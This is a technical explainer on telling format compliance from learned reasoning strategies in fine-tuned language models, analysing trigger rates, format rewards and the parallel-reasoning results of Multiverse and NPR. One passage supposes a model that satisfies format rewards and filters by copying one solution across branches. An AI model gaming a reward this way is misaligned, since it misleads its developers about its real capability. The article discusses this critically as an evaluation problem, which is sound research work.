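# Format compliance or learned reasoning strategy: how to tell them apart in fine-tuned language models

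## Following a format and using a strategy

Language models solve hard problems more reliably when they write out their reasoning before answering, and developers now train them to do so. Some of that training also teaches a fixed format. For example, a model may learn to start with a short list of approaches, work through each under its own tag, and end with a summary. A model that repeatedly uses this format may have learned a problem-solving strategy that changes its answers and that it uses where it helps. Or it may use the format because it was prompted to or was rewarded for it in training, and reach its answers much as it did before. A single response rarely shows which of these explanations is correct.

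Papers on such models usually start by reporting the trigger rate, the share of responses in which a given format or behaviour appears at least once. For branching formats, papers also call it the parallel rate or parallel ratio. This use of "trigger" is unrelated to backdoors, where a trigger is a secret phrase that switches on behaviour an attacker planted in training. We would expect a high trigger rate whether a model is following a format or using a strategy, so the rate alone does not distinguish them.

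### How training installs a format

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train a model further to reproduce example responses. For a prompt $x$ and an example response $y$, training pushes down the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

which adds up, token by token, how improbable the model found the next word or word fragment. When the goal is reasoning, as Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, $y$ is a long written-out rationale followed by the answer. Nothing in the formula separates layout from content. The tag that opens a branch counts in the same way as the algebra on which the answer turns, and the tag is much the easier to predict, since it is the same every time.

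In reinforcement learning (RL), a scoring rule grades the model's own responses, and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and coding, the grader can be a simple program that compares the final number with a known answer or runs the code against test cases. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way with no SFT stage beforehand. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

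Often the grader checks layout as well. The format reward is the part of an RL score that depends on layout and not on whether the answer is right. DeepSeek-R1-Zero earned it for enclosing its reasoning in a designated pair of tags, at the same weight as accuracy, and Guo and colleagues deliberately put no constraint on what stood between the tags. Other developers weight it differently. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) has the formula

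$$r = 0.9\, r_{\text{acc}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{format}},$$

where each term is 1 or 0, so a wrong answer in the right layout earns 0.1 and a right answer in the wrong layout earns 0.9. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Parallel Reasoner*, used a harsher rule to get a model to branch. A response that failed their format check took a penalty of up to 2 points and got no credit for its answer; one that passed scored +1 or −1 depending on the answer. Under that rule a correct solution in the wrong layout scores below zero.

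A prompt alone can also produce a format. The template for DeepSeek-R1-Zero explicitly described the required tags. An instruction to use the format is a cue, and so is anything else in the input that was always present when the model trained on the format.

### What a branching response looks like

Wu and colleagues have their model write a plan that lists one-sentence strategies, then a self-contained analysis for each, then a passage that compares the analyses and draws them together. Here is an invented example in that shape, for the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5:

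- *Plan.* (1) Count the multiples of 3 and the multiples of 5, then remove the ones counted twice. (2) Count within a block of 15 numbers and scale up.
- *Branch 1.* 33 + 20 − 6 = 47.
- *Branch 2.* Each block of 15 holds 7 such numbers. Six blocks reach 90 and give 42; then 93, 95, 96, 99 and 100 make 47.
- *Summary.* Both counts give 47.

A branch is one of several side-by-side lines of reasoning in a response, each supposedly independent of the others. A parallel block is the tagged part of the response that holds the branches and, in most formats, their summary. A long response can contain several blocks in a row. A sequential fallback occurs when a model trained to branch writes one ordinary chain of reasoning instead. The line between branching and fallback is not always clear. For example, the sample layout that Wu and colleagues print includes a block with a single plan and a single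 analysis, which has all the right tags but no branching.

### Three meanings of "parallel"

Researchers use "parallel" to describe tagged text, a way of running the model, and a way of searching, so readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

Tagged text is the weakest of these. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, and each token can draw on everything before it, so in the example above the number 47 is already in the context when the model writes Branch 2. Wu and colleagues call this "simulated parallelism", and use the term for their model after its first round of RL, when it wrote branches in the correct layout but each branch could still draw on the earlier ones.

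Concurrent generation is a matter of software, and so is the degree of parallelism, meaning how much of a response the software generates side by side. *Multiverse* (Yang, An and colleagues, 2025) alters the model's attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier tokens, so that no branch has access to the text of its siblings. Its engine detects the tags, generates the branches at the same time, and rejoins them for the conclusion. The benefit is mainly speed, up to a factor of two per token for the 32-billion-parameter model. Isolation also means that when two branches both reach 47, their agreement gives some check on the answer. Without isolation, the second branch may have copied the first.

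Exploration, a search that tries different ideas, needs no tags. Yang and colleagues analysed reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had written in the ordinary sequential way. More than 98% of the traces contained stretches that could have run in parallel, about seven per trace. Most of these (79%) divided the work, for example into separate cases that the answer needs in full. Only 19% were alternatives, some of which would turn out not to matter, and only these count as exploration here. The models could do something like branching but could not reliably label it. When the team described the permitted structures to DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked for them explicitly, the models marked about 90% fewer structures than were implicit in their reasoning.

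A system can have any of these without the others. Self-consistency samples many complete answers concurrently and takes the majority answer. It uses no tags and does nothing to make the samples differ in approach, but it still raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the AIME from 77.9% to 86.7%. A model can also write tagged branches and run them in isolation, yet use the same idea in every branch.

### Five signs of a strategy

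Format compliance means that the output text has the required tags or layout, regardless of the content. A short program can check this, which is why format compliance works as a reward. A reasoning strategy is a way of solving problems that affects the answer and that the model uses where it helps, whether or not it is asked to. No short program can check for a strategy, but researchers can test for five signs of one.

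1. The branches differ in substance. Branch 2 above would fail if it restated 33 + 20 − 6 in new words.
2. The answer depends on the branches. Suppose an experimenter replaces both results with wrong numbers and the summary still reads 47. Then the number came from somewhere else.
3. The model branches where branching helps. This is selectivity, the tendency to use a format more on problems where it raises accuracy. A model that opens three branches to add 2 and 2 lacks it, even if branching raises its average score.
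4. The format appears without a cue.
5. The format carries over to tasks unlike those in training, and still helps there.

Some of these signs are weaker evidence of a strategy than others. A model that saw only branching responses during SFT will branch by default, without instruction, so uncued branching is stronger evidence when the model is also selective about when it branches. Layouts transfer to new tasks as readily as strategies do, which is why the last sign requires branching to help on those tasks as well as appear in them. Branches that differ in substance are hard to produce by following a format alone, but a model can write two such branches and use neither.

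The signs can also conflict within one model. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared DeepSeek-R1 with six smaller models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on its reasoning, and with instruction-tuned versions of the same six that had not had this training. Using problems on which other researchers had timed human volunteers, they tested whether the models wrote longer reasoning where people took longer. The correlation averaged 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.53 for the small models without the training, and 0.34 for those with it. The training raised the small models' average accuracy from 85.7% to 90.0%, but it made them worse at matching the length of their reasoning to the difficulty of the problem.

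That split is striking, but human response time is a proxy for difficulty, not a measure of where longer reasoning helps, so the result is only indirect evidence about selectivity. The comparison also counts only the thinking section for the students but the whole response for the untreated models. Hu and colleagues further conclude that the students inflate their output by a factor of about 2.44 regardless of how complex the problem is. They get that factor by fitting a line to each model's average tokens per unit of accuracy, and these averages cannot show how the inflation varies from one problem to the next.

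Given results like this, many models can't be classified as simply following a format or using a strategy. A model can show two of the signs clearly, a third weakly, and the rest not at all.

### The imitation debate

This worry predates branching formats. In 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's responses and reported that the models nearly matched it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built such imitators with up to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The imitators learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitator 81%, compared with 83% for a second sample from ChatGPT. But on Natural Questions, a test of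 factual recall, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 17 to 10 after training on the broad mix of ChatGPT conversations.

The list figure is a close precursor of the trigger rate, but it covers only the questions on which ChatGPT wrote a list, so a model that wrote lists everywhere would have scored 100%. Imitation did raise the score of the same 7-billion-parameter model, from 17 to 22, when Gudibande and colleagues trained it on 6,000 question-and-answer pairs of the kind in the test. Still, their results show that a model can acquire layout and tone without the ability that usually accompanies them, and that human raters can miss the difference.

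The superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed the same year, holds more generally that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. The idea is still current, and *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) summarizes SFT as the stage that teaches form.

The trouble is that "superficial" can mean several things. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, gave it a measurable sense. For a task $T$, a target performance $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

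$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\},$$

the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target when it can use the model. The hypothesis then says that this length is small for many tasks that would be hard without the model. Nobody can compute the true minimum, but any working program sets an upper limit. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the three pre-trained models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, took the largest of them to 72.2%. Squeezing out the last of the available performance could cost far more, around 6 gigabytes for the smallest model.

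Half a kilobyte can hold some instructions or a few worked examples, but hardly arithmetic, so most of what solved the problems must already have been in the weights. Some of the improvement may be only a matter of format, if the unaided models did not put their answers where the scorer looked for them. Yang and colleagues trained their branching model on 1,000 examples in three hours. So little training could have taught the model only the tags, but it could likewise have drawn out a strategy the model already had.

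Evidence since 2023 is mixed on whether SFT teaches reasoning. Yu and colleagues cite evidence against this view from an experiment in which ten examples with corrupted content were enough to improve a model's performance. They also cite work in which models trained on shortest solution paths never learned to backtrack, while models trained by RL did. The supporting evidence they cite includes studies in which SFT enlarged the set of problems a model could solve at all, and one in which models combined simple learned skills to solve harder, unseen problems.

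Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found conditions under which each side seems right. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model had improved at mathematics but barely at anything else, which is the result usually cited as evidence that SFT only memorises. After eight passes, it had also overtaken the base model on coding, science and instruction-following. The model picked up the outward form of the reasoning first, with responses becoming very long early in training while scores on many of the tests dipped. Later the responses shortened and the scores recovered.

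Their most telling test used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target number. The game requires trial, error and backtracking, but almost no mathematical knowledge. Training on 20,000 Countdown solutions raised the same model from 77.8% to 91.5% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and from 44.1% to 53.0% on graduate-level science questions. Training on real mathematics problems with the exploratory reasoning removed reached only 82.4% and 48.3%. The model seems to have learned a procedure from Countdown and applied it to new tasks. However, a model trained on long traces also tends to write more before it answers, and Yu and colleagues warn that studies of long reasoning often fail to separate the effect of its structure from the effect of the extra tokens.

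Ren and colleagues then fine-tuned four Qwen3 models of different sizes on the long mathematics traces. The 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, and its responses became concise. The 1.7-billion-parameter model improved little or got worse on every test, and its responses stayed long. Both had trained on the same examples for the same number of steps, so the training recipe alone is not enough to tell whether a model has learned a strategy or a format.

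## Counting how often a model branches

The most direct way to find out what training has left behind is to run the model and count. Wu and colleagues did this for their own branching model, Native Parallel Reasoner (NPR), and for Multiverse-32B, the model of Yang and colleagues. They define the trigger rate as

$$\text{parallel rate} = \frac{N_{\text{parallel}}}{N_{\text{total}}} \times 100\%,$$

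where $N_{\text{parallel}}$ is the number of solutions "exhibiting parallel reasoning" and $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of test cases. Seven of their eight benchmarks are collections of mathematics problems, including two years of the AIME, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and the easier AMC contest. The eighth, ZebraLogic, consists of logic-grid puzzles, where the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house and what each person owns. The last column below gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model from which Yang and colleagues started, as a rough guide to how hard each benchmark is.

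| Benchmark | Multiverse-32B trigger rate (%) | NPR trigger rate (%) | Starting model's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 76.0 | 100.0 | 80.4 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.0 | 100.0 | 62.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 69.5 | 100.0 | 46.4 |
| Minerva-Math | 66.9 | 100.0 | 40.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 10.4 |
| HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 100.0 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 62.9 | 100.0 | 15.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 45.8 | 100.0 | 43.6 |
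| Mean | 64.9 | 100.0 | 38.0 |

Wu and colleagues interpret the spread in Multiverse's branching rates as "inconsistent internalization of parallel strategies". They attribute it to the training schedule, which began with ordinary sequential examples and moved gradually to branching ones. They take NPR's constant 100% rate as a sign that branching has become its "default problem-solving mode".

The two models differ in much more than the schedule, though. Multiverse-32B has eight times as many parameters as NPR, comes from an older generation of Qwen models, and learned to branch through SFT on 1,000 examples. NPR went through SFT and then RL, using 8,000 problems. Wu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter Multiverse from the same Qwen model as NPR. It would have made a much closer comparison, but they left it out of their table of trigger rates.

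### Failure or choice

Another possible explanation for the varying trigger rates in the Multiverse column is that the problems differ between benchmarks. Yang and colleagues built the model to choose when to branch by writing or omitting the tag that opens a parallel block. To prepare the training data, they had another language model mark steps as parallel only if none of them used another's output, and told it not to split a group in which most steps depended on each other. A model that learned this well would branch on problems that divide into independent parts and write one chain for the rest.

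On this reading, NPR's 100% branching rate is the odder result, because a model that branches every time can't branch more often where branching helps. Any selectivity NPR has must be in how much it branches.

Wu and colleagues lend this reading some support. Elsewhere they put the fallback rate of earlier models at more than 30%, and write that these models "choose run vanilla AR generation to reach better performance", where "AR" (autoregressive) means ordinary sequential generation. If that is true, the fallbacks are selective, and it's hard to see why they should count as a failure to internalize anything. But Wu and colleagues don't compare the accuracy of Multiverse's branching and sequential responses, so their explanation is only a guess.

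A better argument for their position, which they don't make, comes from the training data. Yang and colleagues made their branching examples from the same collection of reasoning traces in which they had found parallel structure almost everywhere, so nearly every example should contain at least one parallel block. By the end of training, the model saw only these examples. A model that reproduced them faithfully would open a block almost every time, but Multiverse-32B does so in about two thirds of its responses. A shortage of divisible problems in the benchmarks probably doesn't explain the difference, because the training set also consists of mathematics and science problems, and it would be surprising if a third of contest mathematics problems couldn't be divided.

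### How much of the variation is noise

Whether the differences between benchmarks are real depends partly on how many responses each trigger rate is based on. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so one response per problem could give a rate of 60.0%, 63.3% or 66.7%, but not the reported 62.9% or 65.0%. Wu and colleagues sampled eight responses per problem when they measured accuracy on the smaller benchmarks, which makes 240 responses for each AIME. The reported rates match 151 and 156 out of 240, so they probably come from those same responses, although the paper doesn't give the counts.

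For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent responses, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which comes to 6.1 percentage points for AIME 2024. The margin on the difference between two such rates is larger, nearly 9 points. The two AIME rates and the HMMT rate lie within 2.1 points of each other. AMC 2023 is 7.1 points above the lowest of them, against a margin of about 8. All of these gaps could easily be noise.

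The true margins are probably wider, because eight responses to one problem are not eight independent observations. If Multiverse-32B tends to treat a given problem the same way each time, the extra responses tell us little about how it would treat other contest problems. The usual correction multiplies the margin by

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of responses per problem and $\rho$ is the correlation between responses to the same problem. With $m = 8$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the margin for AIME 2024 grows from 6 points to 13. With $\rho = 1$ it is 17 points, no better than with a single response per problem. (This applies to claims about contest problems in general. For the rate on these particular 30 problems, agreement between responses makes the estimate more precise.)

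The low rate on ZebraLogic is too far below the rates on the three larger mathematics benchmarks to be explained by noise. Wu and colleagues scored one response to each of ZebraLogic's 1,000 puzzles, so the margin of error is about 3 points. The three mathematics benchmarks, also scored on one response per problem, have rates 21 to 30 points higher. It is less certain that MATH500 has a higher rate than the contests. Its rate is 13 points above the AIME 2024 rate, a clear difference if the AIME responses are independent, but not if they are strongly correlated.

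The value of $\rho$ would also help distinguish failure from choice. Suppose Multiverse-32B branches at random, with a 62.9% chance on each response regardless of the problem. Then all eight responses would agree on whether to branch for only about 2.5% of problems, or less than one problem in a set of 30. If the model decides based on the problem, all eight should agree for most problems. Wu and colleagues could presumably check this from their responses, but they report only totals. Agreement wouldn't prove that the model branches where it helps, since it might be reacting to the wording or to the length of the solution, but random branching would be strong evidence against selectivity.

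NPR's 100% also has a margin of error, even though the formula above gives zero. If the true fallback rate is $q$, the chance of seeing no fallback in 240 independent responses is $(1-q)^{240}$. That chance drops below 5% once $q$ exceeds about 3/240, so the result is compatible with a fallback rate of up to roughly 1.25% on AIME problems. In the worst case, where all responses to a problem agree, there are effectively only 30 observations and the limit rises to about 10%. ZebraLogic gives a much tighter limit of 0.3%. Wu and colleagues developed NPR at BIGAI, a Beijing institute whose public description of the model, *Native Parallel Reasoner (NPR)*, gives the more cautious figure of "near 100%". With either figure, the difference from Multiverse is far too large to be chance.

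### Whether the rates follow difficulty

Across the seven mathematics benchmarks, Multiverse-32B's trigger rate falls as difficulty rises. The correlation between the trigger rate and the starting model's accuracy is 0.95. If the model branched selectively, one might expect the opposite, since trying several approaches seems most useful when the first is likely to fail. The correlation with Multiverse-32B's own accuracy is 0.83, but that accuracy is a worse measure of difficulty because branching may have affected it.

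Seven averages are not much data, and the differences among the hardest contests are within the noise. Still, the direction is notable because harder problems usually get longer responses. A longer response has more chances to open at least one block, which by itself should raise the trigger rate.

The pattern doesn't rule out selectivity, because branching may not help most on the hardest problems. An easy problem may split into three cases, while a hard one may need a long chain of steps that each depend on the last. Parallel branches in Multiverse's source traces mostly divided up the work, so a model trained on those traces might well branch less on harder problems.

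A shortage of long training examples could also lower the trigger rate on hard contests. Yang and colleagues tested Multiverse-32B with and without the phrase "in parallel" in the prompt. Without it, the model generated less text in parallel on the AIME than on tasks with shorter responses, which they attribute partly to a shortage of training examples longer than 16,000 tokens. If the trigger rate is lower for the same reason, it reflects a gap in the training data rather than good choices about when to branch or a format followed inconsistently across subjects.

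Difficulty can't explain the low trigger rate on ZebraLogic. The starting model scored 43.6% there, between its scores on Minerva-Math and OlympiadBench. A straight line fitted to the mathematics benchmarks would predict a trigger rate of about 69%, but the actual rate is 45.8%. Wu and colleagues interpret the gap as sensitivity to subject matter, which is plausible for a model trained on mathematics and science. But logic-grid puzzles also differ in structure. Each deduction tends to narrow the next, so a model that branched only on independent steps would have fewer opportunities to branch. NPR branched on every ZebraLogic puzzle, so the solutions can be written in branches, but this doesn't show that they should be.

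### How much of a response is parallel

The trigger rate measures presence and ignores amount. A response of 10,000 tokens counts once, whether it contains a single short block or consists almost entirely of blocks. Yang and colleagues report the amount as a degree of parallelism, which they describe in one place as the ratio of generated tokens to "sequentially generated tokens". That could be taken to mean the tokens outside the blocks, but the caption to their results makes the definition clearer:

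$$D = \frac{\text{total tokens generated}}{\text{actual generation length}}.$$

All tokens in parallel branches count toward the numerator, but only the longest branch counts toward the length. A fully sequential response has $D = 1$. A response with two parallel branches of 500 tokens each and 500 tokens of other text has 1,500 tokens and a length of 1,000, so $D = 1.5$.

With the phrase "in parallel" in the prompt, Yang and colleagues measured 1.18 on AIME 2024, 1.17 on GPQA-Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions), and 1.15 on both AIME 2025 and MATH500. These are low values for a model that branches in most of its responses. If a fraction $f$ of the tokens lies in blocks with $b$ branches of equal length, then

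$$D = \frac{1}{1 - f\left(1 - \frac{1}{b}\right)},$$

and with two branches per block, values of 1.15 to 1.18 correspond to 26% to 30% of the text. With three branches, about a fifth of the text would be enough.

Some of the shortfall comes from responses that don't branch at all. If 35% of the AIME 2025 responses are sequential and the average $D$ over all responses is 1.15, combining the two papers' figures gives an average of about 1.23 for the responses that do branch. This assumes that the two teams ran the model in similar ways, and Wu and colleagues don't mention which prompt they gave Multiverse when they describe how they counted. Even in a typical response that branches, most of the text is sequential.

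The two measures also rank the benchmarks differently. AIME 2024 has the lowest trigger rate of the seven mathematics benchmarks but the highest degree of parallelism that Yang and colleagues report (1.18). MATH500 has the highest trigger rate and ties for the lowest degree (1.15). The difference in degree is small and may be noise, but a higher trigger rate does not necessarily mean that more of the text is parallel.

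Wu and colleagues don't report a degree of parallelism for NPR. The nearest substitute is their comparison of its generation speed, in tokens per second, with that of a sequential model they trained from the same SFT checkpoint.

| Benchmark | Sequential model (tokens/s) | NPR (tokens/s) | NPR speed-up | Multiverse speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 646.8 | 2,979.8 | 4.6× | 2.4× |
| AIME 2024 | 667.5 | 2,768.5 | 4.1× | 1.6× |
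| HMMT 2025 | 683.8 | 2,784.1 | 4.1× | 2.1× |
| ZebraLogic | 649.7 | 2,245.5 | 3.5× | 1.3× |
| AMC 2023 | 685.5 | 1,986.3 | 2.9× | 1.7× |

NPR's trigger rate is 100% on all five benchmarks, but its speed-up ranges from 2.9 to 4.6, so the amount of parallel text seems to vary a good deal. Wu and colleagues note that the gains are larger on harder problems, and say that the model automatically explores more broadly on them. This variation is the best sign of selectivity in their data, and the constant trigger rate doesn't show it.

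Longer branches could produce part of the effect without any broader exploration. Take a response with 200 tokens of planning and summary and three branches of 300 tokens each. It has 1,100 tokens and a length of 500, so $D = 2.2$. If the three branches grow to 3,000 tokens each, $D$ rises to almost 2.9, but it can never exceed 3 without more branches. If the speed-up reflects branching alone, a figure of 4.6 requires at least some blocks with five or more branches, whereas three branches per block would nearly account for the AMC figure. The two sample solutions that Wu and colleagues print to illustrate this adaptivity don't help distinguish broader exploration from longer branches, because both open three branches and then two.

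The speed-up may not come from branching alone. Yang and colleagues found that Multiverse's speed-up grows in proportion to its degree of parallelism. A degree of 1.15 on AIME 2025 should therefore give a speed-up of around 15%, but in the table above, Multiverse runs 2.4 times as fast as the sequential model. The two papers may describe different models, since Wu and colleagues don't specify which size of Multiverse they timed, and the smaller one may branch much more. Differences in software could also contribute. Tokens per second also doesn't measure how long a model takes to reach an answer, since a model that generates text four times as fast but writes twice as much finishes only twice as fast.

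### What counts as parallel

Wu and colleagues don't specify whether a response needs two branches to count as "exhibiting parallel reasoning", or only the tags of a parallel block. Their sample layout includes a single-plan block, and the sample prompt that BIGAI supplies with the model permits such blocks, though it recommends several plans. If the tags are enough, a response made up entirely of single-plan blocks would count as parallel even though nothing in it branches.

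Such responses can't be very common on the five benchmarks with speed measurements, where NPR runs at at least 2.9 times the sequential speed. There are no speed figures for MATH500, OlympiadBench and Minerva-Math. In their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Wu and colleagues describe the result as "100% genuine parallel execution", which refers to how the software ran the responses, not to whether the branches contained different ideas.

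The rule also affects the two models differently. Multiverse's format allows ordinary text outside the blocks, and Wu and colleagues report that, partly for this reason, some of its apparently parallel successes came from sequential generation. A response that solves the problem in the outer text but also contains one small block would still raise Multiverse's trigger rate, while a response with no block, which is equally valid, would lower it. NPR's format puts everything except the closing answer in a block, so a response that follows the format always contains at least one. If the count was based on tags, NPR's 100% measures format compliance, while Multiverse's 64.9% measures how often the model used blocks when they were optional.

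## How rewards, filters, prompts and software set the count

NPR's 100% is less surprising given how Wu and colleagues trained it. In each of three stages, they either rewarded the tagged layout or threw out responses that lacked it.

### Three stages with one target

Stage 1 was the round of RL with the format penalty of up to 2 points. Suppose the model answers correctly with probability $p$ when it uses the layout, and that a malformed response costs $c$ points. A well-formed response then earns $2p - 1$ on average and a malformed one earns $-c$, so the layout pays whenever

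$$p > \frac{1 - c}{2}.$$

The model's accuracy outside the layout doesn't affect whether the reward favours the layout. When Wu and colleagues forced the layout on the untrained model, its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 47.5% to 17.5%. At 17.5%, a well-formed response receives −0.65 on average, so any penalty above 0.65 would still favour the layout. Wu and colleagues don't explain how they graded the penalty, but they describe the resulting model, NPR-Zero, as "optimized primarily to learn the required structured format".

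Stage 2 started again from the original model and used NPR-Zero only to generate examples. NPR-Zero wrote several solutions to each of the 8,000 training problems, and a filter kept only those that were both correct and well formed. The SFT set therefore contained no sequential solutions for the model to imitate. It also left out every problem that NPR-Zero never solved in the layout, so the examples didn't show where branching fails.

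Stage 3 was RL again, with a reward for accuracy alone, but Wu and colleagues removed malformed responses before each update. This filter kept ordinary sequential solutions from ever earning a reward, even though it didn't penalize them, so the model couldn't discover problems on which such a solution would have worked better. The closest it could come was a series of blocks with one plan each.

They also changed how the update treats the tags. Standard RL methods often skip the update for a token whose probability has already moved a long way, and Wu and colleagues found that this could prevent a model from learning the tags. In their version the tags always receive an update. That doesn't necessarily make them more frequent, because the update raises the probability of tokens in responses that scored above the average for their problem and lowers it in responses that scored below. If all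 $G$ retained responses to a problem $q$ start with the same opening tag, the updates to that tag cancel:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat{A}_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{opening tag} \mid q) = 0,$$

since the relative scores $\hat{A}_i$ add up to zero. Stage 3 can still teach the model to list more plans or to open a second block. But it puts no direct pressure on the choice to open the first one, which is all that the trigger rate needs. The high rate probably dates from Stage 2, and Stage 3 kept it in place.

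The software also constrains the output. Wu and colleagues ran the model on their own engine, which checks the layout before each branching and allows it only if the layout is valid. They write on their project page that this ensures "all generated trajectories have valid parallel structure", but acknowledge in the paper that rare violations still occur. They don't explain what happens to a response when the engine blocks a branching. If the engine discards the response or tries again, the failure isn't counted.

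An engine can write some of the tags itself. In the Multiverse engine, on which NPR's is based, the model writes the tag that opens a block and a list of outlines. According to Yang and colleagues, the engine then counts the outlines, starts a branch for each one, and writes the branch's opening tag. When the branches have finished, the engine writes the tag that opens the conclusion. A branch that reaches the length limit waits for the others, so a block can get its conclusion even though one of its branches stopped before finishing its argument.

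A model could solve each problem in its usual way in the first branch, repeat itself in the others, and copy the answer into the summary. It would pass the format check in Stage 1 and the filters in Stages 2 and 3, and end up with a trigger rate of about 100%. A model that really compared different approaches would end up with the same rate, so the rate gives almost no reason to prefer one explanation over the other. It does show that the training achieved reliable format compliance, which Yang and colleagues couldn't get from much larger models by prompting.

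### The authors' reply

Wu and colleagues anticipate this objection. They write that NPR is "not merely a consequence of format supervision" and that it emerges from aligning the format, the parallel structure and the policy in turn. Their evidence is about accuracy:

| Model | AIME 2025 (%) | Mean of eight benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model (Qwen3-4B-Instruct) | 47.4 | 63.7 |
| Starting model with the layout forced on it | 17.5 | not reported |
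| After SFT on branching solutions | 42.9 | 59.0 |
| After sequential RL from that checkpoint | 49.2 | 62.0 |
| NPR | 50.4 | 65.0 |

The rise from 17.5% to 50.4% shows that the layout alone doesn't produce NPR's accuracy. But most of that rise reverses damage the layout did. A model could recover by learning to fit its old reasoning into the new tags. On average, NPR finishes only 1.3 points above the starting model.

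The comparison with sequential RL is better evidence. Both models started from the same checkpoint and trained on the same problems, and NPR scored higher on all eight benchmarks. But the sequential model is a weak baseline. It started from a checkpoint that had just learned to branch, and it ended 1.7 points below the model that had received no extra training. The two runs also seem to use different RL algorithms, since the changes to clipping and score normalization are part of NPR's version. Some of the 3-point lead could come from those changes.

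Wu and colleagues also trained a weaker starting model, Qwen3-4B in non-thinking mode. Its mean score rose by 24.5 points, 19 of them from SFT. This model has no sequential version for comparison, so the gain might have come from practice on correct worked solutions, whatever their layout.

These results make it plausible that NPR's later training changed more than the layout of its output. They don't make the trigger rate more informative, because Wu and colleagues report it only for the finished model. If the SFT checkpoint already branched every time, as its training data suggests, the rate was at its maximum while accuracy was still below the starting model's.

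### What the prompt asks for

A cue in the test prompt can raise the count without any further training. In *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) introduced Diverse Parallel Thinking (DPT), an RL method that rewards a model when its branches begin differently. In both training and testing, they instructed the DPT model and the other branching models in their comparison to insert a parallel block "whenever you encounter a step that may benefit from multiple perspectives or independent reasoning". Each block must have at least two independent branches that don't refer to each other, followed by a summary. The models should repeat this as needed without mentioning that they are doing so.

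Both sample responses that Qian and colleagues print still open with a plan to use parallel blocks, one inserting "a parallel block at an intermediate step" and the other inserting them "as needed". The models had clearly picked up the language of instructions to use such blocks, so their branching is hard to call spontaneous.

Still, the instruction leaves the decision to the model, and DPT doesn't always branch. Its trigger rate is 60.4% on AIME 2025, 61.7% on AIME 2024, 82.5% on AMC 2023 and 95.9% on a subset of MATH. These rates can't show whether the model branched because it judged that a step would benefit or because the instruction happened to produce a block.

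NPR may have had a much stricter prompt. In the usage example on the model card for BIGAI's *NPR-4B*, the prompt requires an answer "strictly following" the tagged format and treats anything else as invalid. It forbids text outside the structure, apart from the final conclusion, and adds that multiple plans "will be awarded". That wording would suit a prompt written for RL, but neither the paper nor the model card identifies the prompt behind the benchmark results. BIGAI refers users to its code repository for the scripts that run the model, and the test prompt may be there. If it resembles the usage example, a response without a block would violate an explicit instruction, and the gap between NPR's 100% and DPT's 60% on the AIME could be due largely to the different prompts.

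The meaning of Multiverse's trigger rate of about 65% depends on the prompt Wu and colleagues used to test it. Yang and colleagues trained the model on branching examples with the words "Think step by step and in parallel" and on sequential examples with "Think step by step", so it had a specific cue for each format. If the test prompt included "in parallel", the model failed to branch about a third of the time despite the cue. If the prompt left those words out, the model branched in most of its responses even though the prompt matched its sequential examples, which would be modest evidence of a strategy that doesn't depend on the cue.

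It is unclear which prompt Wu and colleagues used. Yang and colleagues describe how their two test prompts differed but don't give the full text. A copy of the Multiverse README on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, still has the evaluation code on its to-do list. There is one hint that Wu and colleagues omitted the phrase. Their trigger rates are higher on MATH500 than on the AIME, and Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in the degree of parallelism when they left the phrase out, but not when they included it. Three benchmarks are too few to settle the matter.

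### From tags to a percentage

Even with the responses in hand, the rate depends on the counting rule. Take ten invented responses from a model trained to branch:

- Six contain a complete block with at least two branches.
- One contains a complete block with a single branch.
- One reaches the token limit in the middle of its only block.
- One opens a block and never closes it.
- One has no tags.

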